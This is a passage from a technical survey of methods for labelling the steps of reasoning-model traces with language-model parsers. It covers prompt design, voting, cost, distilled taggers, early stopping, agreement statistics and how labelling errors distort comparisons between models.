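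| A higher share of VERIFY and CONFIRM examples | 0.0 | No |
| Schema facts in a separate block | −0.05 | No |
| Labels of the following fifteen steps | −0.4 | No |
| A second pass that lists every fact in a step | −3.0 on payloads | No |

Retrieved examples helped far more than any rewording of the prompt. To find them, the program replaces names and numbers with placeholders, which makes "So red is clear now" match "So blue is clear now". It then looks for the reference step with the most similar words, giving rarer words more weight. Each example includes the two steps before it, with their labels, and the program uses at most twelve examples per group.

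The examples probably help by showing the parser how the rulebook applies to awkward sentences, which is hard to convey in a definition. The results suggest that the parser isn't simply copying the label of a near-identical sentence. Error rates fell by 3.8 points for steps whose example was a near-verbatim match and by 4.0 points for steps whose example matched only loosely, compared with 0.7 points for steps that received no example.

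The schema facts help separate content from narration. On PlanBench, 87% of steps that name nothing in the schema are META, the operation for steps that change nothing, compared with 6% of steps that name something in it. Moving the facts from beside each step to a separate block removed the gain and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points under strict scoring, which requires an exact match.

Unlike the other changes, the audit can raise the parser's score without changing its output, because it corrects the reference labels. The 1.0-point gain is therefore not all evidence of better labelling.

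Giving the parser labels from later steps reduced accuracy by 0.4 points, even though a sentence such as "Let me try 12" is easier to interpret once you know what the model did next. Li, Wang and colleagues don't explain the loss. The later labels may have contained mistakes, leading the parser to choose labels that fit them.

The smaller effects may not carry over to other data. Repeated runs varied by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, so a change of 0.4 is more than sampling noise. But the team chose every setting on the same 40 traces per task, and its review on unseen traces is still in progress. Own labels and retrieved examples together added about 4 points on PlanBench, but only 1.9 on an arithmetic game and 0.9 on logic-grid puzzles. Schema facts slightly lowered accuracy on the arithmetic game, where the examples already contained worked-out expressions, so the team left the facts out.

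### What a vote can fix

Voting over repeated samples corrects mistakes that vary from one sample to the next. Suppose a parser mislabels 10% of steps, independently in each sample. The chance that at least three of five samples mislabel a given step is then about 0.9%, so a majority vote removes most of the errors.

In practice, errors aren't independent across samples. On PlanBench, 8.2% of steps were mislabeled in all five samples of *ARBOR*'s final configuration. Most of these errors came from a few recurring confusions, such as reading an inference as narration, and adding rules or examples didn't fix them. Combining four configurations and 16 samples gained one more point, but the team decided the combination wasn't worth adopting because it was no longer a single configuration.

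The votes are useful even when they don't change the label. A 3–2 split marks a step that a person should check, or one whose label the taxonomy may not determine. A 5–0 vote is weaker evidence for the label than it appears, because a parser that misapplies a definition will do so every time.

### Keeping the parser blind

If the prompt reveals which model wrote a trace, or whether the answer was right, that information may affect the parser's labels. The parser might label "Wait, let me reconsider" as careful checking in a successful trace but as aimless repetition in a failed one. A comparison between correct and incorrect traces would then partly measure this bias. Researchers can blind the parser by leaving the model's name, the reference answer and the grade out of the prompt, and by mixing traces from different models in the same run.

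The classification prompt in *Apriel-Reasoner* omits the model's identity and any grade, but GPT-5.4 still sees the full list of steps, including the final answer, and may be able to judge whether that answer is right. *ARBOR* uses a window of thirty steps, so the parser doesn't see the ending until it reaches the last groups.

A prompt can't hide a model's style from the parser. *ReasonOps* identifies which model wrote a trace from how its sentences begin, and a parser may pick up the same differences. The parser also can't be blinded to correctness when the labels depend on it, as the reversions in *SCOPE-RL* do.

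### The cost of labelling 500,000 traces

The number of steps per call makes a large difference for a training set like that of Li, Xi and colleagues, which has about 500,000 traces of about 200 steps each. At 15 steps per call, each trace takes 14 calls, because the last five steps require a separate call.

The token estimates below assume 1,500 tokens of definitions and examples in every call, 20 tokens per step, and the fifteen preceding steps as context.

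| Procedure | Calls per trace | Total calls | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step per call | 200 | 100 million | 182 billion |
| Fifteen steps per call | 14 | 7 million | 14.7 billion |
| Fifteen steps per call, five samples | 70 | 35 million | 73.5 billion |

Grouping saves so much because each call repeats the definitions. Even with five samples per group, it takes about a third as many calls as labelling each step once on its own. The last row corresponds to the procedure in *ARBOR*. The paper's ethics statement gives a figure of one call per step, which doesn't match the fifteen-step groups in its protocol, so the protocol is the better basis for estimating the number of calls in a similar run.

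Belkhiter and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini took about 0.85 seconds to label a step. At that speed, 100 million calls would take 2.7 years if made one after another. Running a thousand at a time would cut that to about a day, but would take the same amount of computation.

### Training a small model to copy the labels

It takes less compute to have a large model label a sample of steps and then train a small model on those labels to handle the rest, which is a form of distillation. Belkhiter and colleagues did this twice with BERT, a small language model from 2018 that is well suited to classifying short texts. They needed a fast tagger because it has to label each step while a reasoning model is still writing.

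*Step-Tagging Early-Stopping* collected traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on about 1,000 competition mathematics problems and 40 graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o-mini labelled the roughly 100,000 steps using the 13 types of ReasonType. The mathematics traces alone took about 22 hours. A separate BERT model was then trained for each of seven types, with extra weight on mistakes involving rare types so that the models would not ignore them.

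The follow-up, *TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026), replaced the seven taggers with a single three-class tagger. Constructive steps restate the problem or recall a definition. Evaluative steps verify something or state a final conclusion. All other steps go into a third class.

The new tagger's macro-F1 over the three classes was 0.82 to 0.83 on held-out steps from its training sources, and 0.76 to 0.88 on the other models and benchmarks in the main experiments. It sometimes did worse on newer models. On science questions answered by DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, macro-F1 fell to 0.69, and F1 for evaluative steps was 0.50. A tagger trained on one model's traces therefore needs to be checked again before it is used on another model's traces.

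The taggers also classify each step from its own text alone. This works for "Let me check that", but not for "10 × 25 = 250", which could be a first calculation or part of a later check, depending on the earlier steps.

### Using the tags to stop a model early

Both papers use the tags to cut off reasoning that no longer seems necessary. *Step-Tagging Early-Stopping* counts steps of one type and stops the model when the count exceeds a threshold. The model then gets up to 100 more tokens to state its best answer. The team used training problems to choose the type and threshold for each model and benchmark, aiming to keep 85%, 90% or 95% of the original accuracy.

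*TRACES* starts from an observation about when models reach their answers. The team asked each model for its current answer after every step. In traces that ended correctly, the first correct answer appeared about a third of the way through on average. Constructive steps were common before that point and evaluative steps were common after it. The stopping rule follows the balance between them:

R = C ÷ (C + E)

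C and E are the numbers of constructive and evaluative steps so far. The model has to stop and answer once R has been below a threshold for five steps in a row. For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and a trace has four constructive steps, R first falls below the threshold at the fifth evaluative step, where it is 4 ÷ (4 + 5), or 0.44. If R stays below 0.5 for the next four steps, the model has to answer. With a higher threshold, it stops sooner.

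The table shows a milder and a stronger setting for each method. The first method's settings are meant to keep 95% and 85% of the accuracy, and the second's are thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7. The two methods ran on different models, so the table doesn't show which is better.

| Method and model | Benchmark | Accuracy with full traces | Milder setting: tokens saved, accuracy | Stronger setting: tokens saved, accuracy |
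|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Step-Tagging*, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.0% | 30%, 86.5% | 43%, 52.7% |
| | MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 92.3% | 16%, 90.9% | 36%, 82.7% |
| | AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 48.3% | 29%, 41.7% | 54%, 28.3% |
| | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 60.3% | 37%, 56.4% | 66%, 48.7% |
| | MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 65.2% | 41%, 67.0% | 63%, 60.6% |
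| *TRACES*, Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 94.9% | 26%, 94.2% | 51%, 90.9% |
| | MATH500 | 88.2% | 27%, 88.0% | 55%, 80.2% |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 54.5% | 13%, 58.1% | 38%, 51.0% |

Both abstracts describe savings of 20% to 50% with comparable accuracy, which fits many of the milder settings but not the stronger ones. On GSM8K, the setting meant to keep 85% of the accuracy kept only 58%. The 14B model writes about 14 steps per problem there, so a threshold one or two steps too low can probably cut off the solution itself. On two harder sets of competition problems, *TRACES* saved 10% to 37% of tokens, and accuracy fell by 1.8% to 14%.

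Simpler prompts sometimes do as well as the tags. Asking the 14B model to reason succinctly cut token use by 21% on MATH500 and left accuracy at 93.3%, which is better on both counts than the milder tag-based setting. On AIME, a prompt that asked for concise reasoning and gave one example cut token use by 22% and raised accuracy to 51.7%, a gain of only two correct answers on a 60-problem test. The tags did better than the prompts on MMLU-Pro.

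*TRACES* also tested a plain token limit, set as a multiple of the model's average trace length on the benchmark. At similar lengths, its accuracy was close to that of the tag-based rule, and where it did better, the margin was at most 2 to 4 points. The tag-based rule's main advantage is that it doesn't require knowing the usual trace length in advance.

### Errors that pass from the large model to the small one

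The F1 scores above measure how well BERT reproduces GPT-4o-mini's labels. If GPT-4o-mini regularly mislabels a plan to check something as the check itself, a well-trained tagger learns the same mistake, which raises its F1 score.

If the large model labels 80% of steps correctly and the small model agrees with it on 90% of steps, with only two types to choose from, the small model's accuracy could be anywhere from 70% to 90%. It reaches 90% only if every disagreement corrects one of the large model's mistakes, which is unlikely because the small model was trained to copy the large model's labels, including the wrong ones.

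There is reason to expect such mistakes here. On 1,000 steps, GPT-4o-mini's labels had a kappa of 0.60 with those of the larger GPT-4o. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.) GPT-4o-mini agreed less with two other models, at 0.46 and 0.39. *TRACES* acknowledges that it includes no study with human annotators, so nobody knows which model was right when they disagreed.

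The team simulated a less accurate tagger by adding errors to GPT-4o-mini's labels. Early stopping worked nearly as well as with the original labels as long as F1 stayed above about 0.7, and the signal disappeared below 0.4. The rule therefore tolerates some added errors, but the simulation can't measure the effect of GPT-4o-mini's own errors because it treats the original labels as correct.

That gap is tolerable for early stopping because the tags only need to indicate when the model has settled on an answer, and the token savings and final accuracy show directly whether they do. A researcher who uses the same tagger to report how often a model verifies its work has no such outcome to check the tags against, and needs reference labels that don't come from GPT-4o-mini.

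## Checking the labels against a reference

Reference labels are made with more care than the parser's, usually for a few dozen traces. Researchers compare them with the parser's labels for the same traces to estimate how often the parser mislabels steps in the thousands of traces that nobody has checked. That estimate depends on the measure of agreement, and even more on how the researchers made the reference labels.

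### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of steps to which two labellers give the same type. It is easy to read, but it tends to be high when one type dominates. Suppose a person and a parser label the same 100 steps, and each labels 70 as deduction, 20 as planning and 10 as verification. The table below is a confusion matrix, which shows how often the parser assigned each label to the steps of each reference type.

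| Person's label | Parser: deduction | Parser: planning | Parser: verification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 64 | 1 | 5 | 70 |
| Planning | 1 | 19 | 0 | 20 |
| Verification | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

They agree on 64 + 19 + 5 = 88 steps. But two labellers who handed out types at random in these proportions would still agree on 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54 of the steps. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With P as raw agreement and Pₑ as chance agreement,

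κ = (P − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ) = (0.88 − 0.54) ÷ (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.74

Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and in this example it also comes to 0.74. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, so different pairs of people can label different traces. By convention, a value above 0.80 counts as strong and one between 0.67 and 0.80 as acceptable.

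The worst problem in the table is that the parser found only half of the verification steps, which the kappa of 0.74 doesn't show. Per-class F1 does, because it combines precision and recall for each step type. Precision is the share of the parser's labels that the reference confirms, and recall is the share of the reference's steps that the parser finds.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

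Against the reference labels, the parser's F1 is 0.91 for deduction, 0.95 for planning and 0.50 for verification. A study of verification would therefore rely on the parser's least accurate labels.

Percent agreement can be much higher than kappa in real data. For *AlphaDiana*, a system for measuring how AI agents perform, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) had two people mark which of 17 kinds of error occurred in each of 42 failed attempts. The two agreed on 86.8% of the 714 decisions, but kappa was only 0.472. Most of the decisions were "no", and two people who seldom say "yes" would agree most of the time regardless of which errors the attempts contained. On the "yes" decisions alone, F1 between them was 0.548.

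Links between steps are a more extreme case. For *ReasoningFlow*, annotators judged 122,630 pairs of steps. If each step has one to two links, only 2% to 3% of those pairs would be linked, so raw agreement is almost useless for measuring whether a parser finds the links.

### How close parsers come to people

Lee and colleagues ran one of the more thorough human checks. Four of them labelled 31 mathematics, physics and chemistry traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, with two people working separately on each trace. They then scored five language models against these labels. The table shows the best model for each task, which are Gemini-3-Flash for types and Gemini-3.1-Pro for links.

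| Comparison | Step types | Links between steps |
|---|---|---|
| Person with person, alpha | 0.885 | 0.919 |
| Parser with person, alpha | 0.820 | 0.677 |
| Parser with person, F1 | 0.865 | 0.646 |

The two rows of alpha values can be compared with each other but not with the F1 for links, because alpha counts "no link" as a category and the F1 doesn't. The parser's alpha is lower than the human alpha by about 0.07 for types and 0.24 for links. Findings about how often a type occurs are therefore more reliable than findings about which steps the answer depended on.

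The parser's common mistakes included labeling facts, reflections and conclusions as reasoning, the most frequent step type. People also disagreed most often over whether a step was reasoning or something else.

These scores are probably a little high. The annotators wrote the scheme, and people who had only the written definitions might agree less. The annotators compared their labels, discussed the differences, and put the results into the guidelines and examples for the parser's prompt. They then scored the parser on the same 31 traces and used the scores to choose the model.

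Zhou and colleagues found much lower agreement between humans with a similar number of types. Three annotators used six definitions to label 60 steps from agents' traces, without seeing the parser's labels. Pairs of annotators agreed on 63.2% of steps on average, with a kappa of 0.470. The parser, GPT-5.6-sol, agreed with individual annotators on 76.0% of steps, with a kappa of 0.644, and with the majority label on 50 of 55 steps (90.9%).

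The parser agreed with people more than they agreed with one another. This can happen because people make different mistakes, so a labeller who stays close to the consensus will match each of them more often than they match each other. The 90.9% figure leaves out five steps on which the annotators had no majority, and these were probably among the hardest. With only 55 steps, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 96%.

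### Labelling afresh or correcting the machine

Correcting a parser's labels is quicker than labelling a trace from scratch, but the two tasks can give very different scores. In a second check for *ReasoningFlow*, one person corrected the machine's labels on 30 traces. The machine's labels had an F1 of 0.909 for types and 0.869 for links when measured against the corrected version, compared with 0.646 for links in the first check. The second set of traces came from other models and tasks, which may explain part of the rise. But a person correcting labels has little reason to delete a plausible link and can easily overlook a missing one among thousands of pairs. Lee and colleagues describe the second set of scores as acceptability judgements and expect that labelling from scratch would give lower scores.

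For *STOP*, a method for shortening training traces, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had one annotator label 463 steps from 20 traces, using five types. The annotator and Gemini-2.5-Flash agreed on 88.9% of the steps. The paper gives no kappa, but this agreement is more impressive than the 88% in the worked example because the types are more evenly spread, which makes chance agreement lower. The paper does give the share of each type in one model's answers to mid-level competition problems. If the sample had the same mix, chance agreement would be about 23% and kappa about 0.86.

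Only one annotator took part, so the 88.9% doesn't measure how often two people would agree. The paper also doesn't report whether the annotator could see the model's labels.

That omission matters more for another of the paper's checks. *STOP* cuts each trace after the first step that states the correct answer. On 50 traces, the annotator and Gemini identified the same step every time. But when Xu and colleagues repeated the procedure with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 865 traces, that model chose the same cut as Gemini on only 40.35%.

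Both results could be accurate if DeepSeek were wrong on most traces. Alternatively, the cut may depend on an earlier stage, in which the parser decides which steps are conclusions. An annotator who started from Gemini's list of conclusions would not notice one that Gemini had left out.

Zhou and colleagues gave their annotators another 60 steps with the machine's suggested label visible, and agreement with the machine was 67.2%, lower than when the label was hidden. The two sets contained different steps, so the comparison doesn't settle how much suggestions influence people. Hiding the suggestions from annotators is easy and avoids this uncertainty.

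### When the boundaries differ

Kappa and alpha, as used here, need a fixed list of steps that everyone labels. Lee and colleagues scored their parser on steps that a person had marked out, but the parser chose its own step boundaries in the 1,260 traces they later analysed. When they compared the two sets of boundaries, 95.6% of the mismatches were places where only one side had split a sentence, and the parser usually made the finer split. They judged from examples that the overall structure stayed much the same. They give no score for the type labels on the parser's own steps.

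Step boundaries can also cause labelers to disagree even when they all use the same boundaries. Xu and colleagues split traces by rule, at sentences that open with words such as "But" and "Alternatively", and attributed most of their label disagreements to this splitting. The affected steps often have two functions, such as exploring an idea and reaching an intermediate conclusion.

When annotators choose their own boundaries, even skilled people can disagree widely. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models on tasks where the annotator must both find and classify the relevant passages. One task was to mark propaganda techniques in news articles, with agreement scored by gamma, a measure related to alpha that first aligns the two sets of passages. The experts who annotated that dataset scored only 0.31 with one another before they reconciled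 their annotations. The best model scored 0.16 against the human annotations.

Kasner and colleagues also judged a sample of the models' annotations without knowing which model produced each one. The annotations they judged correct overlapped with the human annotations on only 24% of characters when the category had to match, and 51% when it didn't. They therefore examined 108 human annotations from a task on errors in automatically written reports. They judged 45.3% of these correct, similar to the 49.5% for the models across two tasks.

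The percentages don't carry over to reasoning traces, because finding passages is harder than labelling steps that someone has already cut, and because these models date from early 2025. For traces too, though, low overlap with human labels may mean that the parser is wrong, that the people are wrong, or that they drew their boundaries in different places. Scoring the boundaries and the labels separately makes these cases easier to tell apart.

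### Agreement or adjudication

If trained people often label badly, agreement with them is a doubtful test of whether labels are correct. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, tested this on messages that teachers had sent to an AI system. Three trained people and five language models labelled each message with one or more codes from a list of 72. They measured overlap as the number of codes two labellers shared, divided by the number that either had used. It averaged 0.52 between people and 0.30 between a person and a model, which would normally suggest that the models labelled worse.

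An education researcher who had not taken part in the coding then compared pairs of label sets without knowing their source. When one set came from a person and the other from a model, the researcher preferred the person's 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%, a difference well within chance. For several codes, the researcher rejected an interpretation that the human coders shared. The coders had held three rounds of discussion before they started, and such discussion raises agreement whether or not the shared interpretation is a good one.

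All these verdicts came from one expert, and the messages were not reasoning traces. The study gives good reason not to treat low agreement as proof of a bad parser, but it doesn't show that parsers label reasoning steps as well as people do.

Li, Wang and colleagues cite it in support of a different standard for *ARBOR*, in which a label is correct if it follows the written rules. They built their reference from 120 traces, 40 for each of three tasks, with 46,984 steps in total:

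1. A stronger model than the parser labelled every step.
2. Language models acting as judges labelled the steps again, using only the written rules. Where two judges agreed, the label stood.
3. A person ruled on each remaining disagreement, after seeing the steps and the rules that might apply.
4. The team added the ruling to the rulebook, and a script applied it to the whole reference.

This produced a reference about a hundred times the size of the one for *STOP*, and a reader can trace a disputed label to a rule. Rules also determine the label for mixed steps, such as sentence 6 of the 18 × 25 example, where a vote could produce either label.

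The reference is weaker because people ruled only on steps where the models disagreed. If the stronger model, the judges and the parser all misread a sentence in the same way, the mistake goes into the reference and the parser's label is scored as correct. A final audit covered the steps where the parser was scored as wrong in all five of its samples, and the reference was right on 90% of them. The audit couldn't find shared mistakes, because the parser matches the reference wherever they occur.

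The table gives the parser's accuracy against this reference.

| Task | Strict | Tolerant | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanBench (planning) | 81.3% | 89.3% | 79.7% |
| ZebraLogic (logic-grid puzzles) | 90.1% | 93.7% | 78.4% |
| 24 Game (arithmetic) | 93.3% | 95.1% | 84.8% |

Strict scoring requires the same operation as the reference, while tolerant scoring also accepts substitutions that leave the tree unchanged, such as labeling a restated fact as newly derived. It also allows some mislabelings that depend on text outside the parser's window. For example, a planned action counts as a restatement if the model proposed it earlier in the same attempt, which may be more than fifteen steps back. Because the reference is inconsistent on such cases, some strict errors may be noise.

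The payload score covers steps with facts or actions to extract, and requires the parser's extractions to match the reference exactly. On PlanBench and ZebraLogic, about one payload in five differs from the reference. The strict figures are more suitable for counting operations, and on PlanBench they are 8 points lower than the tolerant ones.

None of these scores come from unseen traces, since the team's held-out review was still in progress in October 2026. The reference traces also all come from Qwen3-8B, and Li, Wang and colleagues say that anyone applying the parser to another model family would need to retune and revalidate it.

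A good reference needs both an agreement check and adjudication. When two people label the same steps separately, their agreement shows whether the definitions are clear enough for others to apply. Adjudication then makes the labels consistent with those definitions. *ARBOR* gives no agreement figure for two people working separately, so it is unclear how many of its distinctions another team would reproduce from the rulebook. It is safest to measure human agreement before adjudicating, with the parser's output hidden throughout.

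### What to look for in a paper

A claim about one step type needs a score for that type and the number of examples behind it. Backtracking made up 7.9% of the steps in one model's answers. At that rate, the 463 steps checked for *STOP* would include about 37 backtracking steps. A parser that found 30 of them would have a recall of 81%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 66% to 91%. Steps from the same trace also tend to resemble one another, which widens the range. Zhou and colleagues account for this in their error labels by resampling whole problems when they calculate the uncertainty.

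A study that compares models needs a separate parser score for each model's traces. Otherwise a difference in style may be mistaken for a difference in how often the models check their work. The 31 reference traces in *ReasoningFlow* come from one model, while the full dataset covers five.

At least some of the reference traces should be ones that nobody looked at while writing the prompt or choosing the model. Setting them aside takes little extra work at the start, but it is much harder once each awkward case has led to a new rule or example.

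A second parser, preferably from another developer, shows whether the labels depend on the choice of model. Agreement between two parsers is fairly weak evidence that they are right, because they may make the same mistakes. Disagreement is more informative, because cuts that match on only 40.35% of traces can't all mark the first correct answer. Xu and colleagues reran their whole procedure with the second parser, and Lee and colleagues repeated parts of their analysis with GPT-5.1, so both groups could check their conclusions as well as their labels.

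A comparison in *ReasoningFlow* lists three well-known schemes for reasoning-model traces that were published without a test of human agreement: *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, which divides a trace into four stages, and LCoT2Tree and ReJump, which turn traces into trees. The paper's text says that none of the earlier work it discusses measured agreement, but its table credits two other schemes, PARC and *Thought Anchors*, with human verification. A scheme without an agreement test may still work well, but it is worth having two people try it on a few traces before building on it.

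## How labelling errors change the results

A reference sample shows how often the parser misses a type of step or assigns it wrongly. These error rates can be used to calculate how much the errors change any share computed from the parser's labels, and how high the error rates would have to be for labelling errors alone to produce a published difference between two models.

### From true shares to observed shares

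Let p be the share of steps that truly belong to a type. Let Se (for sensitivity, another name for recall) be the fraction of those steps that the parser finds. The remaining 1 − p of the steps belong to other types, and the parser wrongly gives the label to a fraction F of them. The observed share is the sum of the two groups:

observed = Se × p + F × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the true share:

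p = (observed − F) ÷ (Se − F)

In the training data of Li, Xi and colleagues, the parser labelled 33.3% of the steps in DeepSeek-R1's traces and 22.5% of those in gpt-oss-120b's traces as Propose, the type for suggesting an idea or approach. The error rates in the table are assumptions for illustration, not measurements.

| Assumed error rates | True share, DeepSeek-R1 | True share, gpt-oss-120b | True gap |
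|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 33.3% | 22.5% | 10.8 points |
| Se 0.85 and F 0.10 for both models | 31.1% | 16.7% | 14.4 points |
| Same, but F 0.15 for DeepSeek-R1 | 26.1% | 16.7% | 9.5 points |
| Same, but F 0.23 for DeepSeek-R1 | 16.6% | 16.7% | About 0 |
| Same, but Se 0.50 for gpt-oss-120b | 31.1% | 31.3% | About 0 |

In the second row, the parser has the same error rates on both models, so DeepSeek-R1's true share is (0.333 − 0.10) ÷ 0.75, or 31.1%. Whenever the error rates are equal, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by Se − F. Here Se − F is 0.75, so the observed gap is smaller than the true gap but in the same direction.

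In the fourth row, the models don't differ. The parser's false-positive rate is 13 points higher on DeepSeek-R1, where 83% of steps aren't proposals. The extra false positives add about 10.8 points to DeepSeek-R1's observed share of proposals, which accounts for the whole published gap.

Errors also make rare types look more common and common types look rarer. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the observed share is too high when the true share is below F ÷ (F + 1 − Se) and too low when it is above. With Se at 0.85 and F at 0.10, the crossover is at 40%. Both Propose shares are below 40%, so the parser overstates both, the smaller one more.

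With several types, the reported share of each type is a sum of contributions from every true type, weighted by the rates in the confusion matrix. In the 100-step example in the previous section, the parser missed five of the ten verification steps and wrongly labelled five deductions as verification, so its total of ten was correct. Suppose the same error rates apply to a model whose steps are 50% deduction, 20% planning and 30% verification. The parser finds half of the verification steps (15% of all steps) and adds one in fourteen of the deductions (3.6%), so it reports 18.6%. The true share of verification has tripled from 10%, but the reported share has less than doubled. The parser's total can therefore be right for the reference sample and badly wrong for another model.

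### Rare types, transitions and first events

Suppose a type makes up 2% of steps, and the parser has a sensitivity (Se) of 0.90 and a false positive rate (F) of 0.03. In 1,000 steps, it finds 18 of the 20 real examples and wrongly flags 29 of the other 980 steps. Only 18 of the 47 flagged steps, or 38%, are real. The reported share is 4.7%, more than twice the true one. If a second model used the type twice as often, its reported share would be 6.5%, so the doubling would look like an increase of just over a third.

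Studies of how models move from one type of step to the next need two correct labels for every transition. If the parser labels 90% of steps correctly and its errors are independent, both labels are right for only 81% of pairs (0.9 × 0.9). A single wrong label can also affect two transitions. If the parser labels one step in the middle of ten deductions as verification, it adds a false move into verification and another out of it, so the trace appears to contain a brief check that never took place. When errors fall on consecutive steps, fewer pairs are wrong, but the mislabelled steps may look like a genuine episode.

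Labels that mark the first occurrence of something are more fragile still. If the parser has a 1% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in the 30 steps before the real event is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

Labelling errors can shift the apparent position of a model's first check or first correct answer. If the parser has an independent 1% chance of wrongly labelling each earlier step as the event, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 earlier steps is 63%. False alarms place the event too early, and they become more likely the longer the model works before the real event. Missed events place it too late, because the parser then picks the next event of that type. *STOP* uses one such label per trace to decide where to cut, which may partly explain why its two parsers disagreed so often.

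### Random errors and systematic errors

Labelling errors are random here if the chance of a mistake depends only on the step's true type. The parser then has the same confusion matrix for both models being compared, and the observed gap for a type is mostly a smaller version of the true gap. The gap can't change sign unless the parser assigns the label at a higher rate to steps of other types (F) than to steps of that type (Se).

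The measured share of verification also depends on the mix of other step types. Suppose two models both spend 10% of their steps on verification, but one spends 85% on deduction and the other spends 40% on deduction and 50% on planning. The parser in the 100-step example confuses verification with deduction but never with planning, so it would label 11.1% of the first model's steps as verification and 7.9% of the second's.

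Systematic labelling errors depend on some factor besides a step's true type. If that factor differs between the groups being compared, the errors can enlarge, erase or reverse a difference between the groups, and labelling more traces doesn't help.

In the Propose example, the models' wording may have affected the labelling. Li, Xi and colleagues listed words that a student model still predicted poorly after training on the traces. The words included "Perhaps", "Another" and "probably" for DeepSeek-R1, and "Thus", "yields" and "Evaluate" for gpt-oss-120b. A parser that treats tentative wording as a sign of a new idea would have a higher F on DeepSeek-R1's traces than on gpt-oss-120b's. The two published shares are not enough to tell whether this happened, but a hand-labelled sample from each model would show it.

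Trace length can have a similar effect. A parser may be more likely to mistake a restatement for a new deduction when the original statement is hundreds of steps back. Li, Wang and colleagues note that longer traces fail more often, so a labelling error that becomes more common with length would show up as a difference between correct and incorrect traces. Comparing traces of similar length reduces this problem.

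A parser that has access to the final answer can also create a false difference between correct and incorrect traces. Suppose 10% of steps are verification in both groups, and the parser mislabels 3% of the other steps as verification in both. If it finds 90% of the verification steps in correct traces but only 70% in incorrect ones, it reports rates of 11.7% and 9.7%. A reader would conclude that correct traces contain about a fifth more verification.

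### Errors that remain after voting

In *ARBOR*, the parser mislabelled 8.2% of PlanBench steps in all five samples, and a majority vote can't correct those errors. If each sample had an independent 11% chance of mislabelling a step, all five would be wrong on about one step in 60,000.

After the vote, the parser's tolerant error rate on PlanBench was 10.7%. If the 8.2% figure uses the same scoring, about three-quarters of the remaining errors were unanimous. Besides labelling inferences as narration, the parser often labelled restated facts as narration or new inferences, and statements of what the plan needs as decisions to do it. On the arithmetic game, the main remaining error was confusing narration with checks, which would change a count of verification steps.

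These errors are systematic, meaning the same kinds of sentence trigger them each time. A model that writes many such sentences will have more mislabelled steps.

### Boundaries and labels that build on one another

A confusion matrix compares labels on steps that the parser and the reference share, so it leaves out steps that appear only in the parser's version. If the parser splits verification steps in two for only one of the models being compared, that model's share of verification steps rises even though every label is right.

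Scoring overlap with and without the category, as Kasner and colleagues do, helps to distinguish boundary errors from type errors. A low score without the category suggests boundary errors, and a large gap between the two scores suggests type errors. A researcher can correct a share for both by computing the confusion matrix over tokens and reporting the share of tokens.

Errors also spread when a program uses each label to interpret later steps, as in *ARBOR*. If the parser labels "Now I pick up the red block" as META, the program doesn't record that the model is holding the block. The next step, in which the model stacks it, may then look impossible, even though both steps were sound. Li, Wang and colleagues traced all twelve steps that their method had flagged as failures and one expert annotator had rejected. Three came from parser errors. The parser had labelled an illustration as a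 derivation, and in two other steps it had recorded several actions as one.

The reference traces for *ARBOR* average about 390 steps. At the tolerant error rates for the three tasks (4.9% to 10.7%), a trace of that length would contain roughly 20 to 40 wrong labels that could change the tree. An error on an abandoned branch may do no further harm, while an error in a fact that the model uses throughout can affect dozens of later judgements. Label accuracy doesn't show how often each kind of error occurs, so a pipeline like this also needs a direct check of its final output.

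### How often labelling errors change a conclusion

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often errors in machine labels lead a study to the wrong conclusion. They had 18 language models, each with several prompts, label the texts from 37 social science labelling tasks that already had human labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Most studies of step types also test whether a label is more common in one group than in another.

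The team ran each test with the human labels and again with the model labels. For GPT-4o, the results were as follows:

- When the human labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one 26.3% of the time.
- When the human labels showed a significant difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 31.7% of the time and reversed it 4.3% of the time.

When the two cases were weighted equally, the lowest rate of wrong conclusions was 31%, and the smallest models were wrong about half the time. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by about 40% on average.

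Accurate labels gave only limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, a configuration with an F1 of 93% still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Baumann and colleagues also compared the models with simulated labellers that made random errors. For several models and tasks, the language model's errors distorted the results more than random errors at the same F1, as one would expect if they were systematic. High agreement between human annotators didn't predict fewer wrong conclusions either.

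Wrong conclusions were most common near the threshold for statistical significance, where error rates approached 70%. Prompt style made little difference on average, but the choice of model and prompt could still decide an individual result. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. Some false positives are expected with at least 90 combinations per task, so this figure mainly shows how easily a researcher could find a significant result by trying many parsers and reporting one. Researchers can largely prevent this by fixing the model and prompt before looking at the results and reporting every combination they tried.

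The rates shouldn't be applied to reasoning traces, because the texts were tweets, essays, news articles and manifestos, and GPT-4o is much weaker than the models researchers now use as parsers. The human labels are also imperfect, and a result close to the threshold can change from one sample to another even without labelling errors. But the study shows that a good F1 score is not enough to trust a comparison between groups.

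### Correcting the shares

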